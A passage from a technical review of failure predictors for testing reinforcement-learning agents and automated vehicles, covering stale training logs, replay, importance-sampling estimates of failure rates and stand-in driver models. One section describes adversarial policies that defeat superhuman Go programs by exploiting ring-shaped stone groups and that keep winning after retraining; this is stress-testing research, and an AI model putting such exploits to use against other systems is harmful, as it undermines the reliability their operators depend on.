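A failure predictor learns from a weaker agent's mistakes, which the finished agent may no longer make. This does little harm if training reduced the agent's failure rate by a similar factor in every situation. But if training mostly fixed the situations where the agent used to fail most and neglected the rest, testers who follow the predictor will test situations that are now safe. In the tasks that researchers have studied, earlier failures have usually still helped predict later ones, although few of the agents were very reliable.

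### What has to carry over

The method relies on the order of risk staying the same. If the weak agent is more likely to fail from *x* than from *x*′, the strong agent should be too:

*f*(*x*, weak) > *f*(*x*′, weak) implies *f*(*x*, strong) > *f*(*x*′, strong)

The level of risk can change by any amount. The factorisation *g*(*x*)*h*(*a*) is sufficient for the order to hold but not necessary.

Candidate ranking can work even if the order holds only roughly, because it beats random testing whenever the highest-scored initial conditions are still riskier than average.

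Suppose two kinds of initial condition, A and B, each make up 1% of the total, and the agent never fails from the other 98%. For a car, A might be tracks with a hairpin and B tracks with two quick bends in opposite directions. A weak agent fails 30% of the time from A and 1% of the time from B. A predictor trained on this agent's log gives A the highest scores, so a tester who draws enough candidates runs only A. The table shows the average number of episodes to a first failure for this agent and three possible successors.

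| Agent | Fails in A | Fails in B | Random testing | Testing only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 30% | 1% | 320 | 3 |
| Both risks cut a hundredfold | 0.3% | 0.01% | 32,000 | 330 |
| A mostly fixed | 0.1% | 1% | 9,100 | 1,000 |
| A completely fixed | 0% | 1% | 10,000 | never |

When both risks fall by the same factor, the predictor gives the same speed-up for the strong agent as for the weak one, about 97.

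When A is mostly fixed, B becomes ten times as dangerous as A. Testing only A is still nine times faster than random testing, because A remains riskier than the 98% of conditions that never cause a failure. But B now causes ten out of eleven failures, and testing only A misses all of them. Fixing A completely would reduce the agent's failure rate by only 9%.

When A is completely fixed, the search never finds a failure, while random testing finds one after 10,000 episodes on average. A tester who knew about B would find one after 100.

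### Re-running logged episodes

Xu and colleagues tested how far old outcomes carry over. They ran the finished agent once from each of about nine-tenths of the initial conditions in their three logs. Some logged outcomes were stale labels, meaning the finished agent got a different result. The first two rows of the table show their counts, and the percentages are approximate because they come from rounded failure rates.

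| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures that now passed | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Recorded passes that now failed | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Share of current failures logged as passes | 31% | 57% | 44% |
| Current failure rate of recorded failures | 39% | 41% | 62% |
| Current failure rate of recorded passes | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |

On the humanoid task, over half of the finished agent's falls came from poses where an earlier version had stayed upright. Replaying only the recorded failures would miss all of these falls.

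The log still helped predict failures. The finished humanoid was ten times as likely to fall from a pose recorded as a failure as from one recorded as a pass. The corresponding ratio was about ten in driving and over eighty in parking. Most of the humanoid's falls still started from poses recorded as passes, because the log contained about thirteen passes for every failure.

Some outcomes may have changed by chance. Suppose the humanoid had not changed during this part of training, and that it had a 41% chance of falling from 17% of the poses and no chance of falling from the rest. Running all 10,658 poses twice would then produce a fall followed by a pass in about 440 poses, and a pass followed by a fall in about 440 others. The actual counts were 439 and 406, so chance could explain nearly all of the humanoid's stale labels. Running each pose several times with the finished agent would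 show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

Chance probably explains less in parking, where the simulator adds no randomness. Failures that became passes also outnumbered passes that became failures by more than three to one, which suggests the agent really improved. Random exploration during training could still explain some of the changes.

Stale labels made little difference to the rankings' measured quality. DreamTest learned only from logged outcomes, but Xu and colleagues also judged it by the finished agent's outcomes. Its AUPRC was then lower in parking (0.120, down from 0.156) and on the humanoid task (0.198, down from 0.210), and higher in driving (0.422, up from 0.393). The base failure rate moved in the same direction each time, which explains much of the change. Compared with a random ranking, DreamTest improved from about six times as good to more than eight times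 as good in parking, and stayed at about three times as good on the other two tasks.

However, this experiment covers only a small improvement in the agents. The finished humanoid fell over in 6.6% of the poses, compared with 7.0% in the log. The driving agent failed slightly more often than in its log, and the parking agent's failure rate only halved. An agent's weak spots have much more opportunity to change when its failure rate drops from one in 100 episodes to one in 100,000.

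### Replaying old failures

The simplest way to use a log is to replay its failures, without a predictor. Uesato and colleagues tried this on the humanoid by re-running every pose that had led to a fall during training. They started with the copies of the agent that had the least exploration noise and, within each copy, re-ran the most recent falls first.

For the median agent, replaying recorded failures took 10,000 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing and 33 for the predictor. For one of the five agents, none of the replays caused a fall. The researchers then switched to random testing, which brought the expected total to 220,000 episodes. Random testing alone took at most 180,000 for any agent, so replay must have added at least 40,000 episodes without finding a fall.

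Replay and the predictor used the same training log, yet replay needed about 300 times as many episodes. This is probably because replay treats every recorded fall as a sign of a dangerous pose, even if a random jerk caused the fall or only a much weaker agent would have fallen. The predictor also uses the outcomes from similar poses. If the agent fell once from a pose but stayed upright from twenty others like it, the predictor can give that pose a low score. It can also pick out new poses that are more dangerous than most of the recorded ones.

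In the racing game, the agent had practised on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of its recorded crashes were on tracks that the test could include. When those tracks were replayed, the agent didn't crash on any of them again. The predictor learned from crashes on the harder tracks as well and still achieved its 198-fold speed-up, so a change in training conditions can make replay useless while the predictor remains effective.

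In some of Biagiola and Tonella's tests, replay found more failures than candidate ranking in parking (31 versus 13) and driving (13 versus 5), and both methods found 1 on the humanoid task. The low humanoid count doesn't necessarily contradict the 41% in the previous table, because Biagiola and Tonella used a different log and a stricter definition of failure.

Replay shows which known failures remain, but it can't find new ones. Replay and search also tend to find different failures. Biagiola and Tonella grouped replayed failures with those from Indago's searches and measured how far one method dominated each group, on a scale where 50% means an even mix and 100% means no overlap. The average was 81% when Indago searched with a genetic algorithm and 68% when it used hill climbing. They recommend using both replay and search.

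### Agents that had outgrown their failures

Biagiola and Tonella also tested Indago on the agents they had trained on easier tasks, whose recorded failures had become almost useless. For these agents, the humanoid's starting poses varied a third as much and the tracks had gentler bends. The table shows the average number of failures each method found.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
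| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replay | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hill climbing with a classifier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hill climbing with near-miss scores | 3 | 12 | 10 |

Replaying the weaker agent's failures did no better than random testing in parking or on the humanoid task. The classifier, trained on those same failures, found about three times as many, so old failures can still point to risky areas after the agent has learned to handle the exact situations in which they occurred. But the numbers are small, and in driving the classifier's lead over replay was not statistically significant.

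The humanoid result is the most informative. That experiment's log still contained 318 failures, so a shortage of failures can't explain why the classifier found only 3. More likely, many of the 318 came from weaknesses the agent no longer had.

Near-miss scores probably helped because they also provide information from late in training, when the agent rarely falls but still sags further from some poses than from others.

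The experiment does not show how much of the gain over random testing came from the predictors and how much from the search. Biagiola and Tonella used hill climbing from random starting points with both predictors and did not include candidate ranking. The comparison between the two predictors is fairer because the search was the same for both.

### Why the order of risk changes

**Very early failures** dilute the more informative later ones if the tester leaves them in the log. Suppose the early part of a log has 1,000 failures spread evenly over all initial conditions, and the later part has 100 failures, all in A, which covers 1% of those conditions. Only 110 of the 1,100 failures are in A. The predictor can still learn that A is riskier, but the signal is much weaker than in the later part alone.

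**Fixing the failures that testers find.** Biagiola and Tonella resumed training their agents on the conditions where their searches had found failures, and the agents learned to pass all of them. Developers want this result, but it can also lead to the case in the last row of the A and B table. When a predictor is better at finding the worst conditions, developers fix them sooner, so its scores go out of date sooner.

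**New training conditions.** A developer may change the tasks, the reward or the agent's network partway through a project. If the new training includes many hairpins and few quick double bends, A will improve more than B.

Reliability rose and fell across the 50 humanoid checkpoints that Uesato and colleagues tested. They suggest that catastrophic failures are too rare late in training for the agent to learn much from them. Changes that improve its usual performance could therefore make a rare failure more or less likely with little effect on the training signal. Old weaknesses may survive as a result, which helps the predictor, but new ones can also appear.

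A weaker agent's failures can stop predicting a stronger agent's when the stronger agent reaches situations that the weaker one never did. If a car leaves the road at the first sharp bend, that run provides no information about the bends after it. An agent that can handle the first bend may start to fail at the fifth, in a way that rarely appears in the weaker agents' logs. Language models may likewise develop new kinds of failure as they learn to do new things.

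### Evidence from mazes and Go

Quite different agents can share some weaknesses. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett et al., 2019) studied agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had reached human-level performance on average. The researchers altered the mazes to make them harder for an agent and found surprisingly simple ones in which it never reached the goal. These failures carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different architectures.

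This suggests that some mazes are difficult for many agents, which the method requires. But it doesn't show that the failures persist when an agent improves, because agents with different architectures may be equally skilled. As Biagiola and Tonella point out, the search also produced mazes that could not have appeared in training, whereas a failure predictor typically ranks conditions from the usual distribution.

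Research on Go tests more directly whether weaknesses survive retraining. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and beat a range of other superhuman programs.

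KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind, and the original adversary's win rate fell to 0%. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary's win rate rose to 92%. Its strategy changed only slightly, and the extra training took 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. The developer also added newer attacks to KataGo's training, but another variant of the strategy still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024.

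Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo won nearly every game, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo, even when KataGo used a very large amount of search. All the adversaries in these rounds exploited rings of stones. The differences between their attacks look minor to a human, but KataGo did not generalise well from one attack to the next.

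Attacks on later versions of KataGo usually worked on earlier versions too, but attacks on earlier versions rarely worked on later ones. If other agents are similar, a weak agent's log will include many of the failures that the strong agent still has, along with a larger number that the strong agent no longer has, and the predictor will have to tell them apart.

Changing the architecture did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program without any adjustment. After further training, the adversary won 78%, although the program was using far more search.

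One adversary exploited a new weakness that had nothing to do with rings. It won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version by getting KataGo to give away two stones unnecessarily, though the attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. A predictor trained only on games that KataGo had lost to rings would probably not have given such positions a high score.

The Go results show that the general weakness survived retraining, but they are less encouraging about predictors that never see the new agent, because the successful adversaries had all trained against the version they beat or one much like it. A predictor trained only on an old log is more like the original adversary, which stopped winning. Its advantage is that it can score many different conditions, but it needs to have learned the general weakness rather than one form of it.

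### A check on successive checkpoints

A tester can use the training log to check whether the order of risk has carried over so far:

1. Choose a point late in training, after which failures are still common enough to count.
2. Train a predictor only on the episodes before that point.
3. Use it to score the episodes that came after, with the checkpoint inputs set to the values from the end of its own data.
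4. Compare the failure rate among the highest-scored 1% with the failure rate of the whole later group.

This takes no extra runs, because the later episodes already test the later checkpoints on random initial conditions. It works only if training drew those conditions from their usual distribution. The later episodes also include exploration noise, so a tester with budget left should save a few checkpoints and run them without noise, starting half the runs from random conditions and half from conditions the predictor selects.

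Suppose the next 20,000 episodes contain 100 failures, a rate of 0.5%. A useless predictor would place about one failure in its top 200 episodes. If the top 200 include 20 failures, the hit rate is 10% and the speed-up is 20. Suppose the tester repeats the check later, when the failure rate has dropped to 0.1%, and the top 200 of another 20,000 episodes include 4 failures. The speed-up is still 20, even though the agent now fails a fifth as often. A drop in the speed-up to 5 or 10 would suggest that the predictor is going out of date, although with so few failures it could also be chance.

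Biagiola and Tonella tested their predictors on episodes drawn at random from the log, as did Xu and colleagues. A predictor could therefore learn from failures that happened after some of its test episodes, which makes the task easier than predicting a future agent's failures. Splitting the same logs by time would be a simple way to measure the difference.

The check becomes impractical once failures are very rare. Uesato and colleagues ran 160,000 random episodes for each of 50 humanoid checkpoints and saw no falls from two of them. A tester may be able to measure the speed-up at failure rates down to one in 1,000 episodes, but would have to assume that it holds from there down to one in 100,000.

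### Reducing the risk

The simplest precaution is to draw fewer candidates for each test. In the A and B example, a tester who draws thousands of candidates almost always gets at least one from A, and runs that one. With 50 candidates, there is a 61% chance that none comes from A, and the tester then runs one from B if any were drawn. The table shows the average number of episodes to a first failure, assuming the predictor ranks A first, B second and everything else last.

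| Strong agent | Thousands of candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Both risks cut a hundredfold | 330 | 830 |
| A mostly fixed | 1,000 | 360 |
| A completely fixed | practically never | 420 |

Drawing fewer candidates makes the search two and a half times slower if the order of risk is unchanged, but the search still finds failures if A has been fixed. Drawing fewer works only because the predictor rates B as somewhat risky. If B had never caused a recorded failure, the predictor would rank it no higher than the safe conditions, and the tester would need some random episodes to find it. With half the episodes random and A completely fixed, finding a first failure would take about 20,000 episodes.

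After developers fix failures, they should also update the predictor with the log from the new round of training. Suppose the old log has 100 episodes in A, 30 of which were failures. If the predictor has no information about which checkpoint acted in each episode, the agent must pass about 2,900 more episodes in A before A's failure rate across old and new episodes falls to B's 1%. If the tester instead discards the old records for A, about 300 passes without a failure would show with 95% confidence that A's failure rate is now below 1%.

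## Can a predictor show how often an agent fails, or that it is safe?

A failure predictor can help measure how often an agent fails. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, it cut the number of episodes needed for a rough estimate by a factor of 14 in racing and 34 on the humanoid. It can't show that an agent is safe, because the tester runs few episodes from the initial conditions the predictor rates as harmless and can miss failures there.

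### Finding a failure and measuring a rate

One failure shows that an agent can fail, but not how often it does. The hit rate doesn't show this either, because it depends on the predictor and on how many candidates the tester draws. Someone deciding whether to use the agent needs the base failure rate.

Measuring the failure rate also requires sampling every common kind of failure. Suppose a humanoid falls from twisted poses and from poses that lean backwards. A search that finds only the twisted poses has still found failures, but an estimate based on it would leave out the backward falls.

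### Correcting for the choice of tests

The standard correction is importance sampling, which gives an outcome less weight the more its initial condition was over-selected. If a tester runs twisted poses fifty times as often as they normally occur, each fall from a twisted pose counts as one-fiftieth of a fall.

Let *P*(*x*) be the usual probability of the initial condition *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that the tester selects it. The weight is *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), and the estimate from *n* episodes is

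estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *W*(*x*ᵢ)*c*ᵢ

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if episode *i* ended in failure and 0 otherwise. On average, each episode contributes

Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x*)*f*(*x*) = *p*

so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the base failure rate. This holds however bad the predictor is, provided that every initial condition that can cause a failure has some chance of selection.

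Candidate ranking is unsuitable here. A pose with a middling score would have to beat 9,999 others, so the tester would effectively never run it. Uesato and colleagues therefore used a gentler rule, in which *s*(*x*) is the predictor's score:

1. Draw an initial condition at random.
2. Keep it with probability √*s*(*x*). Otherwise, discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent once. If it fails, add 1/√*s*(*x*) to a running total.
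4. After *n* episodes, divide the total by *n* and multiply by the average of √*s*(*x*) over a large number of random initial conditions.

The average in step 4 needs only scores, which take little compute to produce. If the predictor overstates every risk by the same factor, that factor cancels out, so the high failure rate of the weaker agents in the training log doesn't inflate the estimate.

### The square-root rule

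The square root makes the estimate as precise as possible when outcomes are partly random. The variance of one episode's contribution is

Σ *P*(*x*)²*f*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) − *p*²

and the tester can change only the sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ *P*(*x*)√*f*(*x*))² ≤ Σ *P*(*x*)²*f*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

The two sides are equal only when *Q*(*x*) is proportional to *P*(*x*)√*f*(*x*), so that choice gives the lowest variance.

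Uesato and colleagues proved this for pass-or-fail outcomes and called the general case an open question. Chen and Choe had already solved it in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017), in work on wind turbine reliability. For any measured outcome, the best probability of selecting *x* is proportional to *P*(*x*) times the square root of the outcome's average square at *x*. A pass-or-fail outcome, scored 0 or 1, equals its own square, so the square root term becomes √*f*(*x*).

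Suppose that 1% of initial conditions have a 4% chance of causing a failure, and the rest have a 0.0004% chance.

| Initial conditions | Share of all conditions | *f* | √*f* | Share × √*f* | Share of tests | Weight of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 50% | 0.02 |
| Other | 99% | 0.000004 | 0.002 | 0.00198 | 50% | 2 |

The square-root rule assigns half the tests to the risky 1% of episodes. The base failure rate is about 0.04%, so 10,000 random episodes would contain about four failures, and the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 50%. Choosing 10,000 episodes by the rule would yield about 200 failures and a relative standard error of about 10%. Random testing would need about 26 times as many episodes to be as precise.

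Running half the tests in conditions that almost never cause a failure is worthwhile because selecting in proportion to *f* itself would, by the formula above, give exactly the same variance as random testing. Only 1% of tests would then go to the safer conditions, and a single failure there would count as 101 failures. This would happen in about one of every 2,500 runs of 10,000 tests, and it would raise the estimate to about 26 times the true rate.

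If outcomes involve no chance, *f*(*x*) is always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. A perfect predictor would then select only failures, and the weighted estimate would be exact.

### How many episodes an estimate took

Uesato and colleagues asked how many episodes each method needed to have a 95% chance of estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Reduction |
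|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

If each episode takes 2.5 seconds, estimating the humanoid's failure rate would take about 15 days with random testing and 10.5 hours with the predictor, not counting scoring time.

A factor of three is a wide margin. For an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, any estimate between one in 37,000 and one in 330,000 would count as correct. Random testing can reach that precision after about five failures. The predictor also did clearly better than random testing at other margins the researchers tried.

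These savings are much smaller than those for finding a first failure, which were 198-fold in racing and 3,100-fold on the humanoid. A search for one failure can test only the few worst poses, but estimating how often the agent fails also requires testing less risky ones.

### Choosing between checkpoints

To choose the safest of several checkpoints, a tester only needs to rank them by failure rate. In Uesato and colleagues' comparison of 50 humanoid checkpoints, random testing found no failures in 36, so a tester could only choose among those at random. With the predictor's estimates, a tester could soon rule out the weak checkpoints and choose one that was more than three times as reliable as the average random pick.

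The true advantage may be larger. The researchers judged the choices by failure rates measured over their 160,000 random episodes per checkpoint, which took 231 days of processor time. They counted the two checkpoints that never fell as if each had fallen once, and chance errors in the other measured rates could also have made a good choice look worse than it was.

Ranking checkpoints by failure rate requires less accurate estimates than measuring the rate itself, because an error that affects all checkpoints equally leaves their order unchanged. But if a checkpoint has a new weakness that the predictor misses, its estimated failure rate will be too low, and the tester might choose it for that reason.

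### Does an accurate estimate show good coverage?

Uesato and colleagues argue that their results show good coverage, meaning that the selected tests reach all possible failures. If the predictor had selected some of these failures far too rarely, their huge weights would have made the estimates erratic.

The argument is partly convincing in their experiments, because they could compare the estimates with the true rates, which they had measured with 5 million random episodes in racing and 20 million on the humanoid. But an estimate that left out half of all failures would still be within a factor of three. The results at tighter margins reduce this concern, though they could still have missed a kind of failure that caused a few per cent of falls.

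Most testers have no such benchmark, since anyone who could run 20 million random episodes wouldn't need a predictor. They must judge an estimate by the spread of their own weighted results, and that spread can be small even when the predictor has missed important failures.

To see how, add a hidden danger to the earlier example. Another 1% of conditions also have a 4% chance of causing a failure, but the predictor scores them as safe. The true failure rate is now about 0.08%. In 1,000 selected tests, only about five come from the hidden group:

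- There is an 82% chance that none of these tests ends in failure. The estimate is then about 0.04%, half the true rate. It rests on about 20 failures from the group that the predictor knows about, so its apparent standard error is only about 22%.
- There is a 16% chance that exactly one does. That failure has a weight of 2, which raises the estimate to about 0.24%, three times the true rate.

The estimate is unbiased because the rare high results balance the common low ones. But a tester usually produces only one estimate, and it will probably be too low.

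Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this problem can be severe. In their example, a single input follows a bell curve and the system fails at both extremes, but the tester samples around only one of them. If failures occur more than 4 standard deviations above the mean or more than 3.5 below it, a tester who samples around the upper limit would almost never reach the lower one. The tester would then estimate about an eighth of the true failure rate, and the measured error would still look reasonable.

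Running more tests until the measured error settles down does not reliably fix this. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the measured error will probably pass this check by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) finds that when the tests are poorly chosen and too few, the estimate in effect measures the probability of only some of the failures.

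Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, show that an estimate is reliable exactly when, for nearly all failures that would occur in normal use, the weight is small compared with *np*, the number of failures expected in *n* random tests. In the example with the hidden group, *np* is 0.8 after 1,000 tests, less than the hidden failures' weight of 2. After 100,000 tests, *np* is 80, and one hidden failure changes the estimate by 2.5%. Beh and colleagues also show that if the selected tests cause failures much less often than random ones would, weighting can fail at sample sizes where random testing works.

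Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate the failure rate if the predictor scores some dangerous conditions too low. They give two reasons to think the problem is limited. First, a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk. This helps little if it overestimates every risk by the same factor, because that factor cancels and the dangerous conditions it scores too low relative to others still get too few tests. Second, their humanoid predictor gives high scores to poses unlike any in the log. This helps with unfamiliar poses, but not with a pose that resembles many recorded passes and has since become dangerous.

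A danger that the predictor misses could affect more than the estimate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses one predictor to choose a robot's training data, to decide when a specialist policy should take over, and to choose test episodes. If that predictor misses a danger, the robot gets little practice with that danger and the tester rarely checks for it.

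In the project's physical test, a robot arm had to pick up a banana and put it down in 50 weighted trials. The estimated failure rate was 3.72% with predictor-guided training and 8.53% with randomly collected training data. The weights were so uneven that, by a standard measure, the 50 trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. The reported uncertainty does not account for possible errors in the predictor.

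### What a clean search proves

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 randomly chosen episodes and none ends in failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the base failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. If the predictor chose all the episodes instead, the result gives no bound on the failure rate in conditions the predictor avoided.

If 1,000 of the 10,000 tests were random and the predictor chose the rest, the tester can use only the random ones to bound the overall failure rate. They support an upper bound of about 0.3%, ten times higher than 10,000 random tests would support.

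If the other 9,000 episodes were a random sample of the 1% of conditions with the highest scores, the average failure probability in that group is below about 0.033%. If the remaining 99% are assumed to be no riskier on average, the same limit applies to the agent as a whole. That second assumption depends on the predictor working on the finished agent, and a search that finds no failures is no evidence that it does. The predictor may have chosen the riskiest conditions for a very safe agent, or conditions that training has since made safe.

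Without such an assumption, no choice of tests can beat random testing at proving a low failure rate. Testing some conditions more often means testing others less often, and all the failures might occur under the conditions tested less.

### Running random tests alongside

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel with the predictor. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the failure rate from those tests, and otherwise uses the weighted estimate. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

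The safeguard limits the amount of testing better than it limits the error. Suppose a tester runs 15,000 humanoid episodes of each kind. The random episodes have only about a 13% chance of including a fall, so the tester will almost always use the weighted estimate. If the random episodes include no falls, they rule out rates above one in 5,000. The weighted estimate might be one in 110,000, which is 22 times lower, and the difference could be due to a kind of failure that the predictor missed. It would be sensible to report both figures.

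*Adaptive Monte Carlo via Bandit Allocation* (Neufeld, György and colleagues, 2014) describes a more efficient way to divide tests between methods. The procedure learns which method gives less variable results and uses it more, so the error approaches that of the best method. For rare failures, this could backfire early on. A failure in a random test counts as 1, while one from a condition that the predictor over-selects may count as 0.02. The first failure found by random testing would therefore make its results look more variable, so the procedure would use random testing less.

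Another option is to pool the random and selected tests and weight each one by its overall chance of selection. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that mixing in the usual distribution of conditions limits the weights. If half the tests are random, no condition can have less than half its usual chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 2. With 10% random tests, the limit is 10.

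*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) uses this limit to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate that holds for any number of tests. In a simulation of a car braking behind another, this bound approached the true rate faster than one based on random tests. It is less useful when no test fails. At 95% confidence, *N* tests without a failure give a bound of about 8.6/*N* times the largest possible weight. For 10,000 tests, half of them random, that is 0.17%, while the 3/*n* rule gives a tighter bound of 0.06% from the 5,000 random tests alone.

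Arief and colleagues instead get an upper bound by assuming that making any input more extreme never turns an agent's failure into a pass. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of the whole region. Under this assumption, the estimate can overstate the failure rate but shouldn't understate it by much. The assumption is plausible for a braking car, where a higher speed or a shorter gap only makes a crash more likely, but much less plausible for a humanoid robot's joint angles, since bending one knee further might restore its balance.

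## Do predictors built on a stand-in agent work for real vehicles and robots?

Predictors built on a stand-in agent work well in simulation, where they have cut the number of tests needed to measure a vehicle's crash rate by factors of 27 to about 1,570. There is much less evidence from hardware. Researchers have run such tests with a car on a track and checked predictions on a robot arm, but neither study measured how many physical runs the method saved.

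### Learning from a substitute

A government laboratory that tests a manufacturer's car usually has no training log to learn from. It can instead use a stand-in, such as a standard formula for how people drive, a simulator or an earlier release of the software. Simulated runs are easy to produce, so the tester can collect as many failures as a predictor needs, but those failures come from a different agent than the one being tested.

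When a predictor is trained on an agent's own log, the only mismatch comes from how the agent has changed since. Training on a stand-in adds a second mismatch, between the stand-in and the real system. Earlier checkpoints share the finished agent's design and much of its training, while a formula used as a stand-in driver shares neither, so there is less reason to expect the formula and the real system to have the same ranking of situations by risk. A simulator may also model tyres, sensors or other drivers incorrectly.

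*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) presents a basic method for cars. The method scores each traffic scenario by multiplying the chance that the stand-in crashes in it by how often it occurs in ordinary traffic. It draws most tests from a library of the highest-scoring scenarios, then weights the results so that this selection doesn't bias the estimated crash rate.

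A poorly matched stand-in causes two kinds of error. The library includes some scenarios that are harmless to the tested car, and these waste runs. It also omits some scenarios that the stand-in handles safely but that are dangerous to the tested car. The tester seldom runs those, so the estimate takes much longer to settle.

### Correcting a driver model

The same group added a correction step and, in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020), tried it on cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. They described each cut-in by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They estimated how often each combination occurs from 414,770 recorded cut-ins, divided the range of combinations into 3,420 scenarios and counted an accident whenever the gap fell below one metre.

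Their stand-in was a widely used formula for how a human driver speeds up and brakes behind another car. The car under test, also simulated, combined adaptive cruise control with automatic emergency braking. The mismatch in a scenario *x* is the difference between their failure probabilities:

*m*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, car) − *f*(*x*, stand-in)

If the stand-in always crashes in a scenario and the car never does, the mismatch is −1. If only the car crashes, it is +1. Each test of the car gives one observation of the mismatch, and the correction uses these observations as follows:

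1. Run the car in 50 starting scenarios, about half from the library and half from outside it.
2. Use the results to estimate the mismatch in every scenario.
3. Add the estimated mismatch to the stand-in's crash probability and rebuild the library.
4. Run the car in the scenario that should improve the estimate most, then return to step 2. Stop after 50 of these runs.
5. Estimate the accident rate with tests drawn mostly from the final library.

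Step 2 uses Gaussian process regression, also called kriging, which gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The standard version assumes that the mismatch changes smoothly, but the mismatch jumps where the car goes from just stopping in time to crashing. The researchers therefore first estimated the probability that a scenario has any mismatch, then made separate estimates for scenarios with and without one. This was much more accurate than the standard version.

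The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the accident rate to within 20%.

| Method | Tests | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 190,000 | – |
| Stand-in without correction | 2,090 | 91 times |
| Stand-in with correction | 121 | 1,570 times |

The correction used 100 of the 121 tests, leaving 21 for the final estimate. Those 21 were enough because the car actually crashed in almost every scenario in the corrected library. In all 100 repetitions, the corrected method needed fewer than 2,090 tests.

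The 17-fold gain from correction is probably larger than most testers would get. Feng and colleagues chose a driver model to make the mismatch prominent, so the uncorrected library was worse than it had to be. Their scenario also had only two inputs, so 100 tests were enough to map the mismatch. The researchers left scenarios with many inputs as an open problem.

### Mixing several stand-ins

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) addresses a much larger problem, a simulated car overtaking two others over 20 seconds, with each scenario described by about 1,400 numbers. The researchers used three driver models (normal, aggressive and conservative) as stand-ins and adjusted only their weights, rather than estimating the mismatch everywhere. They learned crash probabilities from runs of the tested car and chose the weights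 that best fitted those probabilities.

| Car under test | Random testing | Equal mixture | Adjusted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to one stand-in | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| Same formula, other settings | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

Adjusting the mixture saved 22% to 38% of the tests, far less than the correction for cut-ins did. In the first row, the identical stand-in received 95% of the weight, yet the estimate still took 2.8 million tests. Most of the remaining tests are therefore probably due to the size of the problem, and a better match would not eliminate them.

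The bigger benefit of a mixture may be that it protects against choosing a bad stand-in. When Yang and colleagues used the conservative driver model alone, the estimate for the first car never reached the true crash rate, because the model avoided crashes that the car did not. An equal mixture of stand-ins gave the right rate for all three cars. This works only if every situation that is dangerous for the car is also dangerous for at least one of the stand-ins.

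A tester can also adjust the results afterwards, without changing how the tests are chosen. In *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) did this with regression in overtaking scenarios and sped up the evaluation about 30 times further.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, corrected failure classifiers for two simulated team games and a simulated two-legged walker. They retrained a classifier on the new results when they had plenty of runs, and adjusted only the mixture of three classifiers when they had few. After 10,000 tests, the mixture ranked failures better than the retrained classifier on all three tasks, with an AUPRC of 0.541 compared with 0.213 in one game. But they had trained one of the three classifiers on the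 tested agent, and the mixture came to rely mostly on that one, so a tester who has only stand-ins would gain less.

The same experiments show why a tester should keep some random tests during correction. On the walker, a classifier retrained only on tests it had selected went from identifying 41% of failures to 4%. When a fifth of the tests were random, it ended at 27%.

### Five to twenty tests

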